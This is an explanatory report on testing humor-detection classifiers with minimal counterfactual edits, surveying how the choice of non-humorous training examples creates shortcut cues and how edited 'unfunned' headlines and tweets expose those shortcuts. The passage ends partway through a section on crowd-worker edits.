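# Testing text classifiers with minimal counterfactual edits, and why humor detectors fail the test

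## What a small edit can reveal about a text classifier

Humor detection is the automatic labelling of texts as funny or not funny. It is mostly done by text classifiers, programs that take in a text, such as a tweet or a headline, and return one label from a fixed set. One way to test such a program is to change a few words of a joke so that it stops being a joke, and check whether the label changes too. For example, deleting "Delicious" from the satirical headline "Scientists Discover Delicious New Species" leaves "Scientists Discover New Species", which could be a real news headline. *Getting Serious about Humor* (Horvitz, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives this deletion as an example of "unfunning", which means editing the humor out of a text while keeping as much of the rest as possible. The serious headline is an unfunned text, and the two headlines form an aligned pair. The deletion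 is a counterfactual edit, a small change to a text that changes its correct label and leaves the rest as it was.

Suppose a detector labels both headlines "humorous". It got the joke right, but its label did not depend on the word that makes the joke. The label came from something still present after the deletion, either in the other four words or in a feature like the length or the capital letters. (The detector's estimated probability of humor may have dropped, but not enough to change the label.) If it labels both "not humorous", it missed the joke, and its correct label on the second headline is little evidence that it can recognize humor. A detector that gives the same label to both headlines in every such pair scores 50%, because it gets exactly one of each pair right. Testing on the jokes alone would not distinguish a detector that always answers "humorous" from a perfect one.

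Correct answers on both texts are encouraging, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. The detector might simply have learned that "delicious" is a jokey word, in which case it would also flag "Chef Shares Delicious New Recipe" as a joke. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* that such tests have only negative predictive power. A failure shows that the model draws the line between labels in the wrong place near that text, but a pass cannot confirm that it draws the line correctly, because nobody can write and label every possible variant.

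### Why an ordinary test misses the problem

The detectors discussed here are fine-tuned classifiers. Their developers start with a pretrained language model such as RoBERTa, which learned general language patterns by predicting masked words in a large amount of text. They add a small output layer that scores each label, then train the model further on labelled examples. Each training step adjusts the model's parameters to make the correct label slightly more probable. This procedure doesn't specify why a text deserves its label, so the model can learn to use any feature that helps predict it.

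To measure how well a classifier works, developers hold back some of the labelled texts. Horvitz and colleagues split 2,951 tweets in a mixture of Hindi and English, already labelled for humor, into a training set (60%), a development set for choosing settings (20%), and a test set for the final score (20%). The test tweets are new to the model, so memorizing the training tweets does not help, but both sets come from the same collection. If the people who built it happened to pick funny tweets about one topic and unfunny ones about another, both sets have the same imbalance, and a model can score well by recognizing the topic.

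Gardner and colleagues call such imbalances systematic gaps. One of their examples comes from SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never occur in pairs where the second sentence follows, in either the training or the test data. A model can use this pattern without comparing the sentences. *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2020) reports that a classifier shown only the second sentence of each pair labels 69% of the pairs correctly.

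*Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) gives a toy example of restaurant reviews in which pizza tends to get praise and sushi tends to get complaints. Half the reviews mention pizza and half sushi, half are positive and half negative, and a number α between −1 and 1 sets how strongly food and opinion are correlated. Positive pizza reviews and negative sushi reviews each make up (1+α)/4 of the collection, and the other two combinations make up (1−α)/4 each. A classifier that labels every pizza review positive and every sushi review negative is therefore right on (1+α)/2 of the reviews. If α is 0.6, it is right on 80% of the training reviews and about 80% of any test set from the same source. In a town with the opposite tastes, where α is −0.6, the same classifier is right 20% of the time.

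In the first collection, "pizza" does predict praise, and Kaushik and colleagues point out that the standard tools of statistical learning do not distinguish spurious associations from genuine ones. They instead use a causal definition, in which a feature is spuriously correlated with a label if intervening on the feature would not affect whether the label applies. The food rule relies on a spurious correlation by this definition, because changing "pizza" to "sushi" in a complaint leaves it a complaint. Likewise, a photograph of a seagull still shows a seagull without the beach. Removing "Delicious" from the headline does change the correct label, so the word is not a spurious cue in that headline. In humor detection, the suspected spurious cues are surface cues, meaning features such as topic, source, length or punctuation that predict the label in a dataset without making a text funny.

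Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, trace such cues to two mechanisms. One is confounding, where a common cause affects both the feature and the label. For example, people who review books may be more cheerful than people who review clothes. The other is selection. Suppose a dataset includes only films with at least a hundred reviews, and most romantic comedies reach that number but only excellent horror films do. Horror will then predict a high rating in the dataset, regardless of how horror films are rated in general. Selection seems the bigger worry for humor, since someone has to choose the texts that are not funny.

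The causal test is harder to apply to real language than to the pizza example. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that features which merely accompany the label are the less common case in language tasks, and that many features that look spurious do bear on the label. Satire has many features of this second kind. In *Reverse-Engineering Satire, or “Paper on Computational Humor Accepted despite Making Serious Advances”*, West and Horvitz (2019) turn "God diagnosed with bipolar disorder" into a serious headline by changing "God" to "Bob Dylan". The subject of a headline is normally a matter of topic, and therefore a surface cue, but here the joke depends on it. The causal test therefore has to be applied to a particular word in a particular text, which is roughly what a counterfactual edit does.

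### Counterfactual edits, adversarial examples and noise

Researchers also make small edits to texts for other purposes, and the results can look similar. These kinds of edits differ in whether they change the correct label and in how a person or program chooses them.

| Change | Example | Correct label | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual edit | "Scientists Discover New Species" | Changes | The detector's answer stays the same |
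| Classical adversarial example | "Researchers Discover Delicious New Species", if that swap happens to fool the detector | Stays the same | The detector's answer changes |
| Random noise | "Scientists Discover Delicoius New Species" | Stays the same | The detector's answer changes |

A classical adversarial example exploits a particular model's weakness. Researchers were already fooling spam filters in 2004 with small changes that left the email readable, according to *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023). The term "adversarial example" dates from 2013. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) says that a good textual example must do more than fool the model; among other things, it should read naturally and keep its original label. Attackers tend to target the words that most influence the prediction, as *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful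 Online Content* (2025) notes. Random noise is added without looking for such words. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) used four fixed operations to make typos (swapping two neighbouring letters, dropping one, adding one, or hitting an adjacent key) and gave every model the same corrupted files.

An edit meant to preserve the correct label may not do so. The survey *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021) cites work in which a significant share of supposedly harmless changes altered the correct label or left human raters disagreeing about it. This problem is presumably worse for jokes than for most texts, since swapping in a synonym can ruin a pun.

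Counterfactual edits and classical adversarial examples test for opposite faults. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) describes image classifiers as too sensitive to changes that are irrelevant to the task and too insensitive to changes that matter. Here f(x) is the model's label for an input x, O(x) is the label people would give it, and x* is the altered input. In a classical adversarial example, O(x*) = O(x) but f(x*) ≠ f(x). The paper adds the invariance-based adversarial example, where O(x*) ≠ O(x) but f(x*) = f(x). A detector that still labels the headline "humorous" after the deletion has failed in this second way.

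Fixing one fault can make the other worse. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested a model that classified images of handwritten digits. Its designers could prove that, for 87% of test images, no change within a set size would alter its correct answer. The team then made changes within that size that turned one digit into another, according to human labellers. The model's answers matched the labellers' on 60% of the images altered by an automated method and on 12% of those altered by hand. It often kept its original answer, as designed, even though the right answer had changed. The figures for digits can't be assumed to hold for jokes, but the logic seems to transfer, since a detector trained to ignore every one-word change would also ignore the loss of "Delicious".

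This explains why the literature seems inconsistent in its use of the word "adversarial". Gardner and colleagues say that adversarial examples are "almost the methodological opposite" of their own label-changing edits, while Horvitz and colleagues describe unfunned tweets as challenging adversarial data. The first statement uses the classical definition. The second fits a broader definition, also given by Tramèr and colleagues, which covers any input that someone creates to make the model's label differ from the true label. The unfunned tweets fit even this definition a little loosely, because no one searched for edits that the detector under test would get wrong. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, wrote the tweets without access to that detector, and human annotators then checked them for humor and coherence. The tweets are "adversarial" in the sense that they turned out to be hard for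 the detector, and each one that it mislabels after labeling the original joke correctly is an invariance-based example.

The meaning of "counterfactual" has also drifted. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) use "counterfactual edit" for a change to the spurious cue that leaves the label alone. To classify biographies by occupation, for instance, they would change the names and pronouns that indicate gender and average the model's predictions over the versions. The need for such a remedy suggests that large language models still rely on these cues. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) uses "counterfactual" for an edit whose main aim is to change the model's prediction, whether or not the correct label changes. Neither definition fits unfunning, where the edit has to change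 the correct label and the detector's answer is being tested.

### From minimal pairs to machine-written edits

Build It Break It, The Language Edition was probably the first organized trial of small edits on text classifiers to attract several teams. Ettinger, Rao and colleagues ran this shared task and described it in *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems* (2017). First, "builders" made systems that labelled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. (Few took part in a second task, on finding who did what in a sentence.) Next, "breakers" saw the systems' output on some development data, then slightly changed each sentence in a new batch to make a pair. Finally, the systems labelled the pairs.

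A pair of sentences "broke" a system if the system labeled one correctly and the other incorrectly. Breakers could change the sentiment between the two sentences or keep it the same. With two possible labels, a system broke on a pair with different sentiments if it gave both sentences the same label, and on a pair with the same sentiment if it gave them different labels. Ettinger and colleagues also wanted the difference between the sentences to be specific enough that a failure had an identifiable cause.

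Six sentiment systems each broke on between 24% and 29% of the pairs. Mahler, Cheung and colleagues (2017), one of the four breaker teams on sentiment, report a much higher average of 72.6% for their own 99 pairs in *Breaking NLP*, which is hard to reconcile with the overall figures. Their individual examples are more useful than either percentage. They changed "I think it's a sweet film" to "I think it's a film", a one-word deletion much like the one in the species headline. The team counted the result as negative, and all but one of the systems mislabelled it. Putting scare quotes around "terrific" in praise of an actor broke all six.

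Mahler and colleagues also included 12 pairs in which the sentiment stayed the same, and every one of the 12 failed to break at least half the systems. They suspected that the edited sentences still contained enough of the original sentiment words to give the answer away. "This is not one of the worst movies of the year", which they labelled negative, fooled none of the systems, and a system that only reacts to "worst" would get it right. Twelve pairs are few, but they suggest that an edit that changes the label can be a better test, because the leftover words then point to the wrong answer. Ettinger and colleagues found on review that some of the breakers' labels were questionable and that some "minimal" pairs differed a good deal, so they recommended outside checks on both the labels and the size of the edits.

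Long before these systems existed, linguists used minimal pairs such as "pat" and "bat", which differ in a single sound, to show which differences matter in a language. In Unfun.me, an online game that followed the 2017 shared task, West and Horvitz had players make satirical headlines serious with as few changes as possible while other players judged whether the results looked real. In 2020 Kaushik and colleagues published counterfactually augmented data, training data that includes both examples and edited versions with a different label. They had paid crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of film reviews, and one neural network trained on the original reviews fell from 79.3% accuracy on originals to 55.7% on the reversed ones. The same year Gardner and colleagues proposed that the makers of a dataset should write contrast sets, small groups of edits around individual test items, and did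 so for ten datasets. They trace their method to minimally contrastive test examples from 2011. Researchers later used language models to write many of the edits. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) cites three systems that did this before the 2024 humor study: Polyjuice, CORE and DISCO. In the 2024 study, Horvitz and colleagues found that GPT-4 can remove humor far more reliably than it can write it. They used its edits to test a detector that labelled 69.5% of ordinary tweets correctly but only 18.6% of those edited to remove the humor.

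## How the choice of non-humorous examples creates shortcuts

To train a humor detector, researchers need jokes and texts that are not jokes, known as negatives. The jokes usually come from an existing collection, such as a joke website. The negatives could come from almost anywhere, so the researchers have to pick a source. If they pick news headlines, the detector can succeed by learning to tell jokes from news, which is much easier than telling funny texts from unfunny ones. Peyrard, Borges and colleagues (2021) note in *Laughing Heads* that earlier tests usually took their serious and humorous texts from entirely different sources.

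### What different negatives leave behind

The best-known early dataset comes from Mihalcea and Strapparava's *Learning to Laugh (Automatically)* (2006). They started with ten one-line jokes, searched for web pages containing any of them, and collected the other lines listed there. After repeating this once and removing duplicates, they had 16,000 one-liners. To keep a classifier from succeeding through differences in length or obvious differences in vocabulary, they used only single sentences of similar length as non-humorous examples. They tried four sources: Reuters news titles, proverbs, statements of common sense ("A file is used for keeping documents"), and sentences from the British National Corpus, a large collection of varied English texts.

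One of their classifiers was naive Bayes, which estimates how typical each word is of each class and combines the estimates as if the words were independent. It ignores word order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" always get the same label. Even so, it distinguished the jokes from Reuters titles with 96.67% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Its accuracy was 84.81% against proverbs, 82.39% against common-sense statements and 73.22% against the British National Corpus. The jokes were the same each time, so the 23-point range comes from the choice of non-humorous examples.

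Some of the cues are easy to identify. The word "you" occurs in more than a quarter of the one-liners, and it has little place in a headline like "Oil prices slip as refiners shop for bargains". A simple rule based on alliteration and rhyme was right 74.31% of the time against Reuters titles but only 53.30% against proverbs, because proverbs use these devices nearly as often as jokes do. (Alliteration can help make a line funny, so it isn't a purely spurious cue.)

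Mihalcea and Strapparava had expected creative texts such as proverbs to be the hardest negatives, but concluded from the results that humor is most similar to regular text. However, the British National Corpus sentences were also the only negatives they had selected one by one to resemble the jokes, which may be why these sentences were the hardest to distinguish from them. When they pooled all four sources, accuracy was 77.82%, lower than for three of the four alone, presumably because the negatives no longer shared a single vocabulary that set them apart from the jokes.

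They also came close to inventing the test this report is about. In a footnote, they observed that "I like kids, but I don't think I could eat a whole one" stops being funny if "chicken" replaces "kids". They used the pair to show that jokes depend on common sense, but did not build a test from such pairs.

Later datasets also took their jokes and non-jokes from different sources. *Humor Recognition and Humor Anchor Extraction* (Yang, Lavie and colleagues, 2015) introduced Pun of the Day, which has about 2,400 puns from a website of that name and a similar number of negatives from news, Yahoo! Answers and proverbs. Short Jokes pairs about 232,000 jokes from online collections and Reddit with a similar number of news texts. *You Told Me That Joke Twice* (Baranov, Kniazhevsky and Braslavski, 2023) reports obscene words in about 20% of those jokes and under 3% of the news texts. The problem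 is worse in the Naughtyformer dataset, which also pairs Reddit jokes with news. Its jokes average 27 words and its news articles 779, so a detector could do very well by checking length alone.

Careful matching doesn't necessarily solve the problem. A Portuguese dataset paired satirical headlines with real ones, and riddles with trivia questions. Inácio, Gonçalo Oliveira and Wick-Pedro (2023), in *What do Humor Classifiers Learn?*, fine-tuned a version of the language model BERT on it and got an F1 of 99.6%. F1 combines precision (the share of texts the model labels humorous that really are) with recall (the share of humorous texts that the model finds), and is high only if both are high.

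The score seemed too good for such a difficult task, so the researchers used SHAP, a tool that estimates how much each part of a text pushes the prediction one way or the other. The detector relied heavily on full stops. In a small sample, all 29 texts that it labelled non-humorous ended with one, while only 9 of the 25 it labelled humorous contained any. Question words pushed the prediction towards "humorous", but the full stop after the answer apparently kept the detector from labelling trivia questions as humorous. In early trials, removing or standardizing the punctuation lowered the score by only 4 points, so the detector must also have used other cues, whether further shortcuts or something about the jokes.

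The same three researchers then helped build a corpus of puns in which every negative is an edited version of a pun. In *Puntuguese*, Inácio, Wick-Pedro and colleagues (2024) report that the same kind of detector had an F1 of 68.9% on that corpus. This is only slightly above the 66.7% that a classifier would score by always answering "humorous" on equal numbers of puns and negatives. The F1 of a classifier based on word counts fell from 96.4% to 17.9%, which means it missed most of the puns.

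### Ten datasets compared

Baranov and colleagues made the broadest comparison. They cleaned nine existing English datasets and built a tenth, Combined, from Pun of the Day, HaHackathon, Unfun (headlines from the Unfun.me game), satirical headlines from *The Onion*, and a sample of Short Jokes. They trained a RoBERTa classifier and a naive Bayes classifier on each of the ten datasets, then tested every classifier on all ten.

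Baranov and colleagues also used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much the vocabulary of the jokes differs from that of the negatives. If p(w) is the share of words in the jokes that are w, and q(w) is the same share in the negatives, the divergence is the sum of p(w) log(p(w)/q(w)) over all words. It is zero if the two classes use every word equally often, and it grows as more words become typical of one class. Swapping p and q changes the result, so they used a symmetrized version that combines both directions. They also smoothed the counts, because a word missing from one class would otherwise make the result infinite.

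If the two directions are added, each word contributes (p − q) log(p/q). For example, if "you" made up 2% of the words in the jokes and 0.5% in the negatives, it would add 0.015 × ln 4, or about 0.02. A divergence of 2 therefore requires many such differences or some very large ones. The measure does not account for word order or text length.

| Dataset | Negatives | Divergence | Naive Bayes, own test set (F1) | RoBERTa, own test set (F1) | RoBERTa, average over all ten (F1) |
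|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 One-Liners | News titles, proverbs, ordinary sentences | 1.70 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| Pun of the Day | News, Yahoo! Answers, proverbs | 1.31 | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.27 |
| English Puns | Jokes without puns, aphorisms | 2.28 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Short Jokes | News | 2.29 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| Reddit Jokes | Jokes with fewer upvotes | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
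| HaHackathon | Mostly tweets, labelled by hand | 1.48 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| FunLines and Humicroedit | The real headlines that people edited to be funny | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.35 |
| Unfun | Satirical headlines that people edited to be serious | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| Naughtyformer | Full news articles | 4.13 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| Combined | Mixed | 1.20 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.80 |

RoBERTa scored above 0.9 on its own test set for every dataset except Reddit Jokes, which has jokes in both classes, so its "non-humorous" label means "less popular". On Naughtyformer, Short Jokes and English Puns, where the vocabularies of the two classes differ most, naive Bayes did nearly as well as RoBERTa. Naive Bayes uses only word frequencies, so a high score on these datasets doesn't require understanding jokes. On the two datasets made by editing headlines, naive Bayes did far worse. RoBERTa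 must have used something other than word frequencies there, but the scores don't show whether it was humor.

Short Jokes was also very easy to learn. RoBERTa reached an F1 of 0.9 with only 0.5% of the training data (2,330 texts), and using the rest raised the score by three points.

### What happens on other datasets

The Pun of the Day model's average of 0.27 includes the 0.98 on its own test set, and would be about 0.19 without it. On the 16,000 one-liners its F1 was 0.01, so it labeled almost none of them as jokes. It had presumably learned what lines from that one website look like. Naive Bayes trained on the same puns averaged 0.47, and naive Bayes had the higher average for five of the ten training sets.

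The Combined model had the best average, 0.80, and Baranov and colleagues conclude that the diversity of training data matters more for transfer than its quantity. This is plausible, but their averages support it less strongly than they seem to, because the Combined model was trained on parts of several of the test datasets. Its average F1 is 0.67 on the five datasets that were not used in its training.

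A detector that labels every text humorous provides a baseline for such figures. If a share s of the texts is humorous, this detector has a precision of s and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 2s/(1 + s). That is 0.67 for a balanced dataset and 0.94 for Naughtyformer, where 89% of the texts are jokes. Its average F1 on the five datasets new to the Combined model would be about 0.77, higher than the model's own. This does not make the model useless, since F1 penalizes a detector more for labeling too few texts humorous than for labeling too many, but it does make a respectable average F1 poor evidence of transfer.

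In *Dark & Stormy*, Govindarajan and Biester (2025) later tested the released Combined model on 1,778 deliberately, comically bad entries to a contest for the worst possible opening sentence of a novel. The model gave them about the same humor scores as ordinary novel openings. Some of this may be due to length, as the entries are more than three times as long as the jokes the model was trained on.

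In *One Joke to Rule them All?*, Turgeman, Shani and Shahaf (2025) tested the effect of diverse training data more fairly. They fine-tuned two larger language models, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, on one, two or three humor datasets and tested them on datasets left out of training. They kept the amount of training data constant and the classes balanced, so always answering "humorous" would give 50% accuracy. Models trained on one dataset were 87% to 97% accurate on that dataset and 51% to 75% accurate on the others. Training on more datasets improved accuracy on the datasets left out of training by roughly 2 to 4 percentage points, a small gain.

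One of their datasets, Dad Jokes, didn't follow the pattern. After training on all three of the others, Mistral scored 55% on it and LLaMA-2 scored 57%. Turgeman and colleagues take this as a sign that dad jokes are an especially complex kind of humor. But the scores may also be low because GPT-4 Turbo had made the negatives by minimally editing less popular dad jokes, so a model that had learned to spot news headlines or routine product questions couldn't use those cues. Models trained on Dad Jokes itself scored 93% to 94%, but that doesn't necessarily show that they understood the humor. GPT-4 Turbo wrote all the negatives and people wrote all the jokes, and an answer like "They lack appendages", to a question about why milk containers can't move, may be easy to recognize as machine-written.

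### Swapping a noun in a serious text

Baranov and colleagues also tested whether a meaningless change could make the models classify a serious text as funny. A program took the last noun in the text, found up to ten words that sound similar, and substituted the one furthest from it in meaning. In "Law catches flies, but lets hornets go free", for example, it replaced "hornets" with "hairnets". The researchers checked a sample of the results and judged that the swaps produced nonsense at most. The correct label therefore stays the same, and a model fails if its prediction changes.

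The model trained on FunLines and Humicroedit labelled 49.0% of the altered texts humorous. The funny headlines in its training data are real headlines with a word or so replaced, and the model seems to have learned to react to any word that doesn't belong. The two models trained on puns changed their answers on about 10% of the texts, perhaps because many puns involve a similar-sounding word.

For the Unfun model the figure was only 2.3%, even though its training data also consists of edited headlines. Baranov and colleagues suggest that the jokes in Unfun are funnier, so a random swap does not resemble them. Another possible reason is capitalization. In the pair they print as an example from Unfun, nearly every word of the satirical headline starts with a capital letter, while the edited version is mostly in lower case. One example can't show that many pairs differ in this way, but if they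 do, a model could rely on the capitals, which swapping a noun would not change.

### The Unfun model and the three novels

Judged by its scores, the Unfun model transfers well. Its average F1 was 0.73, although its training set of 1,253 headlines was the smallest of the ten. It also recognized 99% of a larger collection of *Onion* headlines. Baranov and colleagues call its transferability "quite competitive".

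They then ran all the models on short exchanges of dialogue from three novels and two television series. Nobody had labelled these for humor, but a good detector should find more of it in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and the comic novel *Three Men in a Boat* than in Dickens's sad *The Old Curiosity Shop*, and more in the sitcom *Friends* than in the zombie series *The Walking Dead*. The Unfun model labelled 96% of the exchanges in *Alice* humorous, 100% in *Three Men in a Boat* and 93% in *The Old Curiosity Shop*. It labelled more of the exchanges humorous in *The Walking Dead* (97%) than in *Friends* (79%). It also labelled 99% of a set of plain literal sentences, such as "The food was cold", humorous.

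These findings are compatible, because a model that calls nearly everything funny will miss few jokes. Based on the class sizes Baranov and colleagues list, a detector that always answered "humorous" would also average about 0.73 over the ten datasets. Without the Unfun dataset, that detector would average 0.75 and the Unfun model 0.71. The 99% on *Onion* headlines adds little, since that collection has no non-humorous examples.

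Very little evidence supports the claim that the Unfun model generalizes. Its score of 0.92 on its own test set is still informative, because the non-humorous examples there closely resemble the jokes. But the model was trained only on headlines of about ten words, and a conversation in a novel resembles neither the satirical headlines nor the serious ones, so nothing in training determined how the model should classify it.

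The Naughtyformer model is a clearer case of the same problem. It labelled all of the extra texts humorous, and its F1 on each of the other nine datasets is within 0.02 of the score it would get by labelling every text humorous. Its non-humorous training examples were all hundreds of words long, so it probably classifies any short text as a joke.

Baranov and colleagues also tested two language models without training them on humor data, by asking whether each text was humorous. ChatGPT, in a version from March 2023, averaged an F1 of 0.73, and Flan-UL2, which has 20 billion parameters, averaged 0.77. ChatGPT had the same average as the Unfun model but behaved quite differently, labelling 40% of the *Friends* exchanges humorous and 16% of those from *The Walking Dead*. Both language models put all the novels and series in the expected order, which only three of the ten RoBERTa models did.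 ChatGPT did worst on the datasets made by editing headlines, with 0.42 on FunLines and Humicroedit and 0.56 on Unfun. Its better scores elsewhere are probably not due to memorized jokes. When given the openings of about 12,000 texts, most of them jokes, it continued at most 54 word for word.

### Negatives made from the jokes themselves

One way to avoid taking negatives from a different source is to make them out of the jokes. Winters and Delobelle (2020), in *Dutch Humor Detection by Generating Negative Examples*, did this automatically. Their program took a joke and replaced some of its words, mainly the rarer ones, with words of the same grammatical type from another joke. The answer to one Dutch riddle about something green that sticks to the wall is "Kermit the sticker", a pun on the Dutch word for frog. The program turned it into a riddle about something green that telephones on the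 wall, with the answer "Kermit the spider". The negatives keep the structure of the jokes and contain only words that occur in jokes, so a classifier can rely much less on vocabulary to tell the two apart.

| Model | Accuracy against news | Accuracy against proverbs | Accuracy against generated negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 51.0% | 60.2% | 49.9% |
| LSTM (an older neural network) | 94.0% | 94.4% | 46.8% |
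| CNN (an older neural network) | 93.6% | 94.1% | 47.4% |
| RobBERT (a Dutch model like RoBERTa) | 98.8% | 99.6% | 89.2% |

The two older networks fell from about 94% to chance, so what they had learned about news and proverbs did not help them here. RobBERT still performed well, which Winters and Delobelle see as a large step forward for humor detection. But they also found that the RobBERT model trained on generated negatives labelled 93.23% of the news headlines and 73% of the proverbs as jokes. They suggest that it may have learned to recognize coherent text. The generated negatives are mostly nonsense and sometimes ungrammatical, whereas news headlines, like jokes, make sense.

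Some of the negatives were also still a little funny. When the program changed only "Bruno" to "Bill" in a riddle about the brother of Bruno Mars, the answer "Bill Twix" kept part of the joke, but RobBERT's "joke" label still counted as a mistake. Substituting words at random is therefore not enough, because the edited text has to make sense and stop being funny. The training data probably also needs some ordinary negatives, so that the classifier doesn't learn to treat "not humorous" as "garbled".

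### How to check a dataset

The easiest check is to train a bag-of-words classifier, such as naive Bayes, which uses only word counts. If it scores nearly as high as the fine-tuned model, as it does on Short Jokes, the fine-tuned model's score is little evidence that it recognizes humor. The tokenizer, which splits texts into words, should keep punctuation. Inácio and colleagues got 96.4% from word counts on a Portuguese dataset where earlier researchers had got 75%, and they think the most likely reason is that the earlier tokenizer discarded punctuation. A low score doesn't show that a dataset is free of shortcuts. Naive Bayes was at chance in telling Dutch jokes from news, where the LSTM reached 94%, so it's worth trying a second simple model.

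Length and source need their own checks, because a comparison of word frequencies can miss differences in either. A classifier given only the number of words would quickly reveal the length difference between the classes in Naughtyformer. Classes with similar average lengths can still differ in spread, so Turgeman and colleagues paired each edited dad joke with the real one closest to it in length. Checking source means looking for any website, newspaper or author (including a language model) that supplies only one of the two labels.

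The model should then be tested on a different dataset. The results should give the shares of jokes and negatives it labels correctly as separate figures, alongside the score for always answering "humorous". On average F1 alone, the Unfun model looks as good as ChatGPT. Jokes are often copied, so the same one can appear in both datasets. Baranov and colleagues removed duplicates from their test sets by matching identical wording, which would miss rephrased jokes. The second dataset also needs a different kind of negative. Short Jokes and Naughtyformer both contrast Reddit jokes with news, so a model that has only learned to recognize news could do well on both.

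## Writing edits that remove the humor and little else

Swapping words at random tends to produce nonsense, so researchers have mostly had people or language models write the edits. An editor has to remove the humor while changing little else, and these aims conflict. A one-word change can leave the text funny, but a thorough rewrite gives a detector new differences to rely on, such as length or style.

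### A game that rewards small edits

In Unfun.me, West and Horvitz's online game, the headlines that players edit come from *The Onion*. Other players then move a slider between 0% and 100% to show how strongly they believe that an edited headline is real. The editor's reward is

R = √(r × s), where s = 1 − d/L

Here r is the average rating and s measures how similar the two headlines are. The edit distance d is the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one headline into the other, and L is the number of words in the longer headline. Deleting "Delicious" from the five-word species headline gives d = 1 and s = 0.8. If raters are on average 90% sure that the result is real, R is √0.72, or about 0.85, which the game scales to 850 points out of 1,000. Changing "God" to "Bob Dylan" in the bipolar disorder headline takes one replacement and one insertion,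 so with the same ratings it would earn about 775 points.

The formula multiplies r and s, so the reward is zero if either is zero. With an ordinary average, a player could submit the headline unchanged and still earn half the points.

Raters also need an incentive, because nobody knows the right answer for an edited headline. The game shows each rater an edited headline and an unedited one in random order, and scores only the rating of the unedited one, whose source is on record. If p is the rater's stated belief that this headline is serious, the score is log p when it is serious and log(1 − p) when it is satirical. A rater who is 70% sure that it is serious has an expected score of 0.7 log p + 0.3 log(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.7, so the best strategy is to answer honestly. Without the logarithms, the expected score would be 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), which keeps rising until p = 1, so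 raters would do best to exaggerate.

By the time of the 2019 paper, players had written 2,801 edits of 1,191 headlines. A third of the edits had a distance of 1, and 69% had a distance of 3 or less. Two-word edits convinced raters more often than one-word edits, but larger edits did little better. The ratings stopped improving beyond five words, apparently because some headlines were so absurd that even heavy editing couldn't make them seem serious.

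The most common fault was leftover humor. Of the 1,806 edits with at least two ratings, 654 (36%) seemed serious to most of their raters and 582 (32%) seemed satirical, while the rest split their raters evenly. The 36% is less bad than it looks, because only 57% of genuine news headlines seemed serious to most of their raters. Still, anyone who used the edits without the ratings would label many jokes "not humorous".

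### What the players changed

West and Horvitz examined the 654 successful edits to find out where the humor had been. Replacements made up 61% of the changes, deletions 34% and insertions 5%. In 254 of the pairs they analysed, the player had replaced exactly one phrase. That phrase was a noun phrase 89% of the time, although noun phrases make up 59% of the phrases in *Onion* headlines. It was also the last phrase in the headline more often than expected by chance, and West and Horvitz call such endings "micro-punchlines".

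They then examined these 254 pairs by hand to see how each original phrase contrasts with its replacement. Every pair fitted at least one of six oppositions between something good and something bad. Some pairs fitted several, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Opposition | Share of pairs | Satirical headline | Replacement that makes it serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| High/low stature | 68% | "City opens new art jail" | "museum" for "jail" |
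| Good/bad intentions | 25% | "BP ready to resume oil spilling" | "drilling" for "spilling" |
| Reasonable/absurd response | 17% | "Conservation group condemns waterboarding as wasteful" | "baths" for "waterboarding" |
| No violence/violence | 10% | "Russian officials promise low death toll for Olympics" | "highway" for "death" |
| Life/death | 9% | "Cancer victim given second chance at death" | "life" for "death" |
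| Non-obscene/obscene | 7% | "Tiger Woods announces return to sex" | "golf" for "sex" |

High/low stature has ten subtypes, such as success/failure, rich/poor and human/animal. West and Horvitz also sorted the pairs by three more abstract oppositions from Raskin's 1985 theory of humor, which holds that a joke must fit two conflicting interpretations. Of the pairs, 64% contrast the possible with the impossible, 28% the normal with the abnormal, and 8% the actual with the non-actual. A psychiatrist can diagnose a singer but not God, so "God" and "Bob Dylan" are a possible/impossible pair.

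Most of these headlines rely on what West and Horvitz call false analogy. God and Bob Dylan are both unpredictable. In a person, unpredictability might lead to a diagnosis of bipolar disorder. The satirical headline applies the same diagnosis to God, for whom it makes no sense. Replacing "God" with "Bob Dylan" removes this conflict and leaves the rest of the headline unchanged, so such a small edit can be enough to remove the humor.

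Removing the humor sometimes takes more than one replacement. In "Fort Knox receives $85 from Cash4Gold", the player changed the sum to $85 million and the sender to the Fed. Either change alone would leave an odd headline, since Cash4Gold doesn't send out $85 million and the Fed doesn't send Fort Knox $85. A rule that allowed only one-word edits would therefore leave jokes like this one half removed.

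### Crowd workers and experts

Kaushik and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to reverse the sentiment of film reviews. They told the workers to make each review fit its new label, keep the text coherent, and avoid unnecessary changes. Two workers revised each review. The researchers then read every revision over four weeks and rejected about 2%, mostly spam or reviews whose sentiment hadn't changed.

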